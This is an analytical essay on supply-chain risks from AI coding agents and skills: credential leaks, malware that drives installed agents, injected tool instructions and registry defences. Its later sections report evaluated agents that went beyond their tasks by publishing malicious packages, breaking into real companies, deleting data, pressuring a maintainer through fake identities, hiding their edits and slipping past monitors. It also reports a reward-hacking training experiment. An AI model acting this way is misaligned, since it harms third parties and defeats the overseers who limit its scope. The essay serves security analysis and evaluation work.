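A skill can expose passwords even if no attacker wrote it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on skillsmp.com in February 2026. They searched the text and code for credentials, ran suspicious skills with fake credentials and reviewed the results by hand. They found problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 had problems caused by carelessness and 83 were malicious.

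The most common mistake was printing credentials, which accounted for 73.5% of the problems caused by carelessness. Programmers have long printed a program's data to find bugs, and they sometimes forget that the data includes a password. In an ordinary program, the password appears on the screen or in a log. An agent's harness sends a script's printed output to the model, so the password becomes part of the text the model is working on. Someone who can question the agent, or get it to follow an injected instruction, may then be able to extract the password.

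Fixing the original skill doesn't always help, because people copy skills into their own repositories. The researchers found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories were still in more than 50 copies. A leaked credential therefore has to be replaced, like any other credential published in source code.

The 83 malicious skills were 0.49% of the sample, about three times the rate from January. The February collection included skills that were no longer active, and the researchers used different methods, so the higher rate doesn't show that attacks tripled in a month.

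### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent usually runs under its user's account, so it can open the user's files, run commands, read environment variables and connect to the internet unless the user or the agent's maker restricts it. Chen and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, meaning a program gets all the access of the account it runs under without anyone granting each credential separately. A skill's scripts normally get the same access.

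The malware in the Paperclip campaign checked 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine for files, including keys for logging in to other computers, credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, database passwords, and publishing tokens for npm and PyPI.

Under npm's old default, an install script could read the same files, so an agent adds little to what a malicious package could already steal from a programmer's disk. It adds more through its connections to other services. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. A thief with a stolen password still has to log in, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer that triggers an alarm, while an agent that is already logged in can send an email or change a record itself.

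Many agents ask before they run a command, but this protects users only if they know what they are approving. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a skill that was presented as a tool for making animated images but secretly downloaded ransomware, malware that locks the victim's files until they pay. Once a user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Liu, Wang and colleagues use this example to illustrate the gap between what users think they are allowing and what a skill can do.

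### The Nx attack and agents already on the machine

In August 2025, malware used coding agents that were already installed on its victims' computers. In this attack, known as s1ngularity, an attacker used a stolen npm token on 26 August to release malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript programs, and it had millions of downloads a week. (Nx Console, the extension compromised in May 2026, belongs to the same project.)

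The attacker had obtained the token through one of the project's automated GitHub jobs. The job inserted the title of a proposed code change into a command without checking it, so the attacker put their own commands in the title. This closely resembles the suspected route into Cline, where an issue title may have misled an agent. In the Nx case, the job passed the title directly to the command line, and no language model was involved.

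An install script then searched victims' computers for GitHub and npm tokens, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission requests turned off and told it to search the disk for files whose names suggested wallets or secrets. The malware uploaded what it collected to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

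In this attack the malware used the agents as a tool, and by the replacement test they added very little. The prompt listed the kinds of file names to look for, and an ordinary one-line script can search for file names. Some agents refused the request, which a script would not have done.

A later attacker could make better use of agents. Malware with a fixed list, like the one in the Paperclip campaign, finds only what its author thought of. An agent could read a company's internal notes, work out which system holds the customer records and look for the password in an unusual place. It could also use email or a database through connections the owner had already set up, so the attacker wouldn't have to write code for each one. Security software might also be less likely to flag such a search, because agents open a lot of files in normal use.

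### Browser extensions had similar access

A sceptic could say that people have given add-ons this much access for years. A browser extension with permission to read every website can read its user's email. A VS Code extension generally runs with the user's full privileges, as Nx Console did, and a build-server plug-in, such as Trivy's, may run in the same environment as publishing tokens.

This is a strong objection to some of the claims about skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that skills differ from earlier add-ons partly because they start with the user's privileges, but editor extensions and many packages do too. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare their 26.1% figure with early research that found about 25% of browser extensions asked for dangerous permissions. The similarity means little, because asking for a powerful permission isn't a flaw if the extension needs it.

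The objection is weaker when it comes to who can use the access. An extension normally does what its author programmed it to do, so a stranger can't give it new instructions by emailing its user, even if the extension is malicious. A stranger may be able to give an agent new instructions this way, even if neither the agent nor any of its skills is malicious.

Browser extensions are a partial precedent for this too. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite research that found 1,349 Chrome extensions with flaws that could let a website run its own code inside them. But each flaw was a programming mistake that the developer could correct. If David C is right about prompt injection, developers can't remove the corresponding weakness from an agent in the same way.

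Agents increase the number of outsiders who might be able to use the access that software could already have, but they don't add much to that access.

### How to measure the added exposure

Zimmermann and colleagues counted how many other packages and maintainers someone trusts when installing an average package. A similar count for agents would include everyone who can add text to the model's input.

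Researchers could ask a group of programmers to do comparable work with and without an agent for a month. The researchers would record every piece of outside code or text that the programmer or agent used, who could have written it, and which credentials the programmer or agent could access at the time. Using an agent might lower the count in some places, because an agent can avoid a dependency by writing a short function itself where a programmer would have installed a package.

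This would show how many openings there are, but not how often an attack through one of them would succeed. For that, the researchers could plant harmless test attacks in skills, tool descriptions, project files, documentation and emails, along with fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The programmers working without agents would need to encounter the same material. For each type of input, the expected number of successful attacks is then

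*n* × *m* × *p*

where *n* is how many items of that type someone uses in a month, *m* is the share of them that are malicious and *p* is the chance that a malicious one succeeds. Adding up the results for all the types gives a total with the agent and a total without it, and the difference is the added exposure. The fake credentials would also show how much damage each success could do.

For example, suppose each user's agent reads 1,000 outside documents a month, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and one attack in 100 succeeds. These invented numbers would give 0.001 successful attacks per user per month, or about one a month in a company with 1,000 users. The registry studies help to estimate *m* for skills, though they would have to count installations instead of entries. Estimating the other two numbers requires the experiment, and researchers would have to measure *p* again for each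 new model.

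## Whether agents make compromises faster

Agents might also make attacks faster. Nesbitt complains that agents install packages faster than anyone can review them. A faster attack could mean that more machines install a malicious version before the registry removes it, that the malware does its damage sooner after an install, or that attackers produce new malicious packages more quickly. Agents could affect one of these without affecting the others.

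### Installs during the exposure window

The number of times people and machines install a malicious version is

*installs* = *rate* × *exposure window*

where *rate* is the average number of installs of that version per hour.

Both numbers are known fairly well for Cline. StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, or 500 an hour. Its monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after the publication time that Rizwan gives. If npm had removed the version then, there would have been about 120 downloads at the same rate. StepSecurity sells this kind of monitoring, but the timing suggests that most of the eight hours was due to slow response rather than slow detection.

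The rate is less certain for Microsoft's agent-framework package. Help Net Security reports 192,534 downloads a month, or roughly 270 an hour. The malicious versions were up for 31 minutes and about 8 minutes, so at that rate they would have been downloaded about 174 times in total. TechRadar used a slightly higher rate and estimated around 150 downloads, but that fits only the first version's 31 minutes.

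| Case | Rate per hour | Exposure window | Downloads | At double the rate | With half the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 500 | 8 hours | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| agent-framework | about 267 | 39 minutes | about 174 | about 348 | about 87 |

If agents doubled the rate of compromises, registries would have to remove malicious versions in half the time to keep the total number of compromises the same. That may be achievable, since Cline's malicious version stayed available twelve times as long as agent-framework's.

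The agent-framework estimate is also weak because it uses public download figures, which IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out cover the whole project, not just the two malicious versions. The same method would greatly overstate downloads of the malicious Axios release. Axios gets 100 million downloads a week, which is about 600,000 an hour, or 1.7 million during the attack, but any project with a lock file would have kept fetching the older version.

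Even an exact count of downloads doesn't show how many machines were affected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post about Cline, but the 4,000 were downloads. A build server may download the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to scan them. But a company's internal mirror may download a package once and pass it on to hundreds of machines.

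The counts also don't show whether each install came from an agent, a person, a build server or a scanner. Under the replacement test, an agent's install is extra only if nobody would otherwise have installed the package during the window.

### Harm within seconds

An agent can hardly speed up the damage once a malicious package is on a machine. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 npm packages, some of which imitated AI coding tools, that stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation. The malware then waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more thoroughly. It skipped the wait on build servers, presumably because many of them exist only for one job.

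This malware also tried to use agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), it added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools containing hidden instructions for the assistant to gather login keys and password files. This gave the attackers a second chance to steal the credentials but did not make the theft faster, because the malware was already running on the machine and could usually read those files itself, while an assistant would gather them only when somebody next used it.

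### Shai-Hulud, a worm that needed no agent

Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that appeared on npm in September 2025, is the strongest evidence against blaming agents for the speed of these attacks. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that it infected over 500 packages, and heise online's *After major npm attack* reports that GitHub removed that many from the registry.

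GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains how the npm worm spread. When someone installed an infected package, its install script searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of the victim's packages. Anyone who installed those versions ran the same script, so the whole process could repeat without a language model.

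A second wave in November infected almost 500 packages, according to NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). The malware ran before installation finished and could wipe the user's home directory if it found no usable credentials.

The GitHub repositories counted in this wave were mostly ones the worm created to hold the credentials it stole, rather than infected projects. The often-cited figure of more than 27,000 appears in SecuriTricks' *Shai-Hulud V2 Poses Risk to NPM Supply Chain* (2025). Other counts range from over 25,000 (Unit 42) to over 28,000 (Orange Cyberdefense), perhaps because people counted at different times. New Zealand's notice confirms the number of packages but gives no total for repositories. Unit 42 linked its 25,000 repositories to about 350 users, or roughly 70 each. The worm was still fast, and CyberScoop's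 *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* puts the count above 26,000 in less than 24 hours.

Whether a worm like this grows depends on how many more packages each infected package leads to. Roughly, that is

*rate* × *exposure window* × *t* × *k*

where *t* is the share of installs on machines with a usable publishing token and *k* is the number of packages each token can release. Suppose people install an infected package 100 times an hour for two hours, one install in 400 exposes a token, and each token controls four packages. Each infected package then leads to two more, and the worm spreads rapidly. If registries removed packages after one hour, each would lead to only one more, and the worm would stop accelerating. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores victims the worm has already reached. But it shows how agents could matter even to a worm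 that doesn't use them, because a modest rise in installs might be enough to keep it growing.

Later versions of the worm were faster still. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that on 19 May 2026 attackers released 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in one hour, or about one every six seconds. By August, another variant had compromised over 1,300 package versions, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). The agency adds that the affected packages have a combined 2 billion downloads a month, but this figure measures their normal popularity, not infections.

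### Less human review per change

Agents could also weaken human review of new code. The best evidence comes from a study of 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged.

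By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that people reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but that about nine times as many went without any human review.

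The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which suggests that the code hadn't suddenly become worse. That is weak evidence about malicious packages, though, because the infected agent-framework package kept working normally, so a developer who had added it would have had no reason to remove it. The researchers didn't look at malicious dependencies. They studied a single company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

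Code review also often comes too late. A developer or agent normally installs and tests a package before opening a pull request, so any install script would already have run. Many projects also have a build server that installs the dependencies and runs the tests as soon as the pull request opens. Review can still stop a malicious dependency from reaching everyone else, as it might have in the PromptMink case, but it can't protect the first machine. The check that protects that machine is the decision to install the package, which a programmer leaves to the agent when it runs unattended.

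It's also unclear whether people review an agent's changes less carefully than a colleague's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot averaged 3.6 human reviews, while those from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick ones. But the paper had no review records for pull requests written by people, and its records covered only 5.4% of Codex's. It also found that 0.9% of agents' pull requests contained passwords or keys written into the code, compared with 2.2% of people's.

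### Which versions agents choose

Agents would make attacks like the one on Axios faster if they picked brand-new versions more often than people do. No study cited here measures that directly. The closest, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), compares 117,062 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, checking whether each version had a publicly known security flaw when the pull request opened.

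When adding or updating a dependency, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. For both groups, a fixed version was usually available. Agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

The researchers warn that agents and people may have been doing different tasks. Based on their totals, people's pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies on average, while agents' changed fewer than two. The human group may therefore include many large updates made to fix security flaws, which would explain much of the difference in fixes.

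The study also measures how often agents choose versions with known flaws, which is almost the opposite of what matters for speed. Such versions have usually been around for a while, whereas the malicious Axios versions were dangerous because they were new and nobody had reported them yet. When agents chose a vulnerable version, the nearest fix was in a new major version 36.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for people. This suggests that agents often choose quite old versions, perhaps because those versions appeared in their training data. If so, agents are more exposed to old flaws but less exposed to a package that an attacker has just released.

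How often agents add packages is also uncertain. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, and that 75% of those pull requests specified a version. Singla and colleagues, using data from the same collection, classed about 24,000 (45%) of agents' 53,277 dependency changes as additions. Both findings can be right only if a small number of pull requests added dozens of packages each, or if the two teams counted differently.

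Attempts to stop agents from installing outdated versions could make them more likely to install malicious new ones. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that checks the registry whenever a coding agent declares a dependency and blocks anything but the latest release. This protects against flaws that the latest release has fixed. But on the night of the Axios attack, it would have rejected the safe version and directed the agent to the malicious one. A cooldown does the opposite, making programmers wait before installing new versions.

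There isn't enough evidence to say whether agents install malicious releases sooner than people do. To find out, researchers could give agents and programmers the same tasks and a test registry, publish a harmless new version of a package partway through, and record who installs it and when.

### How fast attackers produce packages

Attackers can use AI as well. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk dates to 29 July 2026, says that many malicious packages used to be recognizable by broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. Attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy code, with convincing documentation, a plausible development history and invented maintainers. They can also vary each copy, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code has nothing to match.

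This is plausible, but Amazon doesn't say how many malicious packages were written with AI or how long they went undetected. It also sells a scanning service. The post's main finding is that one North Korean group was behind several attacks on npm packages, including Axios, and this finding doesn't depend on AI. In the three best-known cases, the group deceived a maintainer. One of them, the September 2025 attack on the debug and chalk packages, reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to research by the security company Wiz that Amazon cites.

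The one concrete example of malware designed to disguise itself with a language model is the npm malware that planted the rogue MCP server. It contained a component that would have used a model on the victim's machine to rename variables, add junk code and make other changes to avoid detection. The Hacker News reports that this component was switched off in the packages researchers found, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

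Attackers could already publish packages in bulk. AWS identified more than 150,000 malicious packages in a single campaign that farmed cryptocurrency tokens. A simple script can generate that many packages from a template. Most of the malicious npm packages that Guo and colleagues examined used no techniques to evade detection, so attackers evidently don't need polished code to get a malicious package published.

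Better disguises could still lengthen the exposure window. GitHub says people publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day, hundreds of them containing malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, because wrongly blocking even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. If AI doubled the number of suspicious packages or made each one harder to judge, packages would wait longer for review, which would give attackers more time even if no victim used an agent.

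Amazon expects attackers to target companies that leave code review to AI by hiding instructions in comments and documentation that tell the automated reviewer to approve malicious code. This is a forecast, but automated reviewers already checked more pull requests than people did at the company He and colleagues studied.

### What registry logs could settle

Registries could answer much of this, because package managers must request a package before installing it. The package managers for npm and PyPI already send some information about themselves with these requests, including whether they seem to be running on a build server. A coding agent's harness could add a similar marker to show that an agent, not a person, ran the command.

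After an attack, the registry could compare agents' share of installs of the malicious version with their share of installs of the previous, clean release over the same length of time after release. If agents made 30% of the clean release's early installs but 60% of the malicious version's, something about the attack would have worked better on agents. If the share was 30% both times, agents would be no more susceptible than other users, though they might still be increasing the total number of installs. To check that, researchers could follow projects before and after their programmers started using agents, as He and colleagues did with pull requests, and see whether installs increased.

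The marker would miss some installs. Agents whose makers left it out would be mistaken for people, and agents behind a company's internal mirror would be hidden unless the mirror passed the marker on. Registries would also have to separate scanners from real users and estimate how many different machines were involved. But even incomplete logs, published with the times when each malicious version appeared, was first reported and was removed, would be better evidence of agents' effect on speed than the current download totals.

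## When the agent itself carries out the attack

Agents can publish packages as well as install them. In 2026, agents run by Anthropic and OpenAI uploaded malicious packages to public registries, and one run by a British government institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. No outsider is known to have tampered with these agents or misled them, so they count as the initiators of these attacks.

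### The package nobody had registered

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Claude Mythos 5 was attempting an exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the target was a fictional company. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The prompt didn't list which systems were off limits.

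By about action 30 of the 1,881 that Anthropic numbered, the model had reached the real internet using credentials it found in the exercise. It had also read a document saying that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, and no package of that name existed on PyPI. By action 69, it had decided to register the name and publish a package that would steal credentials from anyone who installed it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible.

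Getting an account took most of the run. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. The model looked for a free phone number, then tried to raise money for one by using credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency. None of this worked. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published the package more than 1,300 actions after deciding to.

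PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which held working credentials. The package sent the credentials back, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. According to Anthropic, the model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

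In July, Anthropic identified only one of the 15 systems as a scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that were deliberately installing new packages in isolated environments to check them. The count therefore suggests how many companies watch PyPI for new uploads, but it is little evidence of how many programmers an agent could infect in an hour. Programmers were unlikely to install this package, since only a fictional company's instructions mentioned it. The theft from the security company was still real, and that company's business involves handling dangerous packages.

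### What the model made of the evidence

If Mythos 5 had good reason to think everything was simulated, most of the blame would lie with the people who set up the test. That was roughly Anthropic's position in July. The model had noticed early on that PyPI's defences against bots looked like the real internet, and wrote that if it was, publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

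Anthropic later tested how reasonable that conclusion was. It showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of cases. Researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

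The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. These experiments started from a transcript in which the model was already off course, so they may exaggerate how hard it is to stop. Even so, they make sincere confusion a poor explanation for the whole episode, and Anthropic's own description, "reckless", seems about right.

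The company did not identify a single cause, but it did find one way to produce similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations. Rewarding a model for success by any means can evidently make it reckless, but the experiment doesn't prove that this happened to Mythos 5.

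### Anthropic's other break-ins

Anthropic found the PyPI case and two other incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In one of the other incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, downloaded users' data and deleted records. It recognised in every run that the company was real, but mostly assumed that the company must be part of the exercise. A human tester might well attack the wrong company because of a shared name, but would probably check before downloading its users' data and deleting records.

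In the other incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the target as real. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

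The July review also missed an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The figure of 141,006 doesn't show how often models attack real companies, because it counts runs in which internet access was possible, whether or not the model found it. The victims wouldn't have supplied a count either, since the two companies that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

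### Two thousand packages on RubyGems

The agents that flooded RubyGems with more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May do not seem to have been asked to hack anything. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) provides the evidence, which comes from the packages themselves. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, and a member of its security team called the incident a "major malicious attack".

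Many of the packages fetched pages from British local government websites. They did this through RubyDoc.info, which automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages and could be made to run the agents' code in the process. The pages were already public, which puzzled the security companies that first examined the packages. A comment in one package called its code a "malicious crawler".

Some packages also tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw in RubyGems' server that nobody had yet reported. This was potentially much more serious, because these older keys never expired and let anyone holding one release new versions of every package the user owned (RubyGems, 2026). A thief with the right key could have done to a popular Ruby package what the attackers did to Axios. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July and says it found no evidence that the attempts succeeded.

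The researchers attribute the packages to OpenAI partly because hundreds had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names, and the agents' behaviour is better evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, they fetched 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this kind of overlap the most convincing part of the case.

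OpenAI has since accepted that its agents were involved. It told Reuters that they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems said it couldn't tell whether AI agents had made the packages. OpenAI's description of the tasks may be accurate, since looking up council documents is harmless and an agent without direct web access might have found a package registry a convenient workaround. But the description doesn't cover the attempts to steal keys, which had no obvious place in such a task. Kitts and colleagues don't know why the agents made those attempts because they couldn't see the agents' reasoning, though OpenAI presumably has the logs.

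### A maintainer under pressure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, 122 times in all. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread over 10 runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

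In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed the code as a contribution and then used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents attempting the same exercise, and some later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

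AISI partly attributes the misbehavior to a faulty prompt, which in several runs led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and their developers' safety filters were turned off. He was more surprised by AISI's test setup.

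In September, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same kind of thing. This time other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra still carried out some attacks when its instructions limited the scope to certain local systems.

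Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Those runs are harder to blame on the model alone, since an employee who asked and got the same reply might feel entitled to proceed. The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

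### An old technique and ordinary exposure

Varun Sharma (2026) of StepSecurity argues in *Anthropic Incident* that the PyPI incident is a familiar problem: "The lesson is old, even if the attacker is new." In his view, any system that installs unknown packages runs strangers' code, so the risk depends on what that code can reach. The scanner held credentials for other parts of its owner's business, and any teenager could have stolen them with a malicious package.

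Sharma is right about the scanner, but less convincing when he uses the incident to promote StepSecurity's own registry, which checks new packages before a customer's build servers can install them. He was writing in July, when it seemed that ordinary systems might have installed the package. If all 15 systems were security scanners, a screened registry would have protected none of them, because scanners are meant to run unscreened packages. Sharma himself says that a scanner needs to be kept away from valuable credentials.

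The attempt on the open-source maintainer also has a precedent in the XZ Utils backdoor, which came after accounts that investigators suspect were fake pressed the project's maintainer to share control. That campaign took about two years and nearly worked. AISI's agent tried something similar within four days but failed. Fortune reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from their test through a flaw in a package proxy. Vuksan can therefore fairly call all of these supply-chain incidents if he means the route the attacks took.

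When the agent starts the attack, the replacement test asks whether the attack would have begun at all with a script or a person in the agent's place. The attack's route doesn't answer that. A script would have stopped when the package turned out not to exist. A person might have thought of registering the name, especially in a hacking exercise. But someone looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number would probably have realised that the exercise couldn't require this, and Anthropic says much the same. In the RubyGems case, an office worker who couldn't open a council's website would have told their manager.

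People have also caused harm they did not intend. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of computers. But Morris had written his program to enter other people's machines, whereas Anthropic's testers had asked for an attack on a company that did not exist. Sharma says that no human attacker was involved at any step. That is true as far as the real victims are concerned, but people did tell the model to attack something, and the model extended the attack to a real registry.

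### What threat models assume about attackers

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could do and, often, what they want. Most of the assumptions about attackers' abilities in supply-chain threat models still hold when the attacker is an agent. A public registry already has to assume that any stranger may upload malicious code under any unused name. An agent with an account is one more stranger, and the registry can remove its package without knowing why the agent uploaded it. When PyPI removed Mythos 5's package, it didn't know that a model had made it.

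Assumptions about attackers' motives are less reliable. Companies often decide how well to protect something by asking who would want it. The group behind the Axios attack wanted money, and the SolarWinds intruders were spies. Mythos 5 was trying to capture a flag from a fictional company, so nothing about the real victim made it a likely target. Ordinary malicious packages also hit obscure companies, because they affect anyone who installs them, but the attackers still want something the victims have. In the RubyGems case, investigators found thousands of packages gathering information that anyone could read, and couldn't work out what the attacker would gain.

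Many defences also rely on attackers giving up when an attack costs more than it is worth. Requiring a phone number, for example, is a small nuisance to an honest user but a real expense to somebody who needs a thousand accounts. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions trying to open an account. Such persistence costs money, but perhaps not much. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, for $168. The model was following instructions and nobody was actively defending the network, so the result is evidence of what an attack can cost, not of whether a model would disobey.

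The danger also ran outward, from the test to third parties who had not agreed to it and didn't know it was happening. A company normally plans to keep attackers out of its own systems, and a test environment full of invented companies seems to contain nothing worth stealing. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work, but it admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

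When the agent itself carries out the attack, its operator can switch it off, an advantage defenders don't have against a North Korean hacking group. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert and told GitHub what had happened. This advantage depends on the operator noticing the attack and telling those affected. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that, four months after the packages appeared, OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

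### Tests with the filters turned off

Anthropic and AISI had both turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic, the filters on one of its released models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, and Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of them. Anthropic was testing its own products against attacks it already knew about. The tests also showed that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated.

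The models still had their safety training, so the incidents show what that training failed to prevent in models told to hack. In a simulated copy of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Neither figure applies to someone using Claude to fix a website. Hacking exercises encourage a model to be persistent and inventive, and testers run them thousands of times, so they will turn up rare behaviour that most users never see.

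The distinction between a test and ordinary use is not completely clear, though. Some of Anthropic's partners can use Mythos 5 without its cyber filters for their own work, and in August the company was still writing safety rules for them.

The RubyGems case is the hardest to dismiss as a product of hacking tests because, if OpenAI's account of the agents' work is right, nobody had asked them to attack anything. OpenAI said that they were in a training run and that such agents generally did tasks like writing reports and filling in spreadsheets. However, it hasn't said which filters were on, and much less is known about these agents than about Mythos 5. A training run is not a public product either.

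## Package-security controls that carry over, and their limits

Most package-security controls work the same way regardless of who the attacker is, as PyPI's removal of Mythos 5's package showed. Several check where a file came from, how old it is or whether it has changed, rather than what it contains, so they should protect a skill's written instructions as well as they protect code. Scanning is harder because it requires judging what the contents would do.

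### Pinning

Pinning locks a dependency to one exact version or content hash. A project pinned to Axios 1.14.0 would not have fetched 1.14.1 on the night of the attack.

A hash is safer than a version label, because someone can move a label, as attackers did with Trivy's in March 2026. A build job that named the original commit by its hash would have kept running the old code. (A commit is a saved state of a project in Git, the program most developers use to track changes. Git identifies each commit by a hash, usually 40 characters long.)

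Pinning to a hash works as well for instructions written in English as it does for code. Anyone who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills while they were still harmless would never have received the malicious setup guide.

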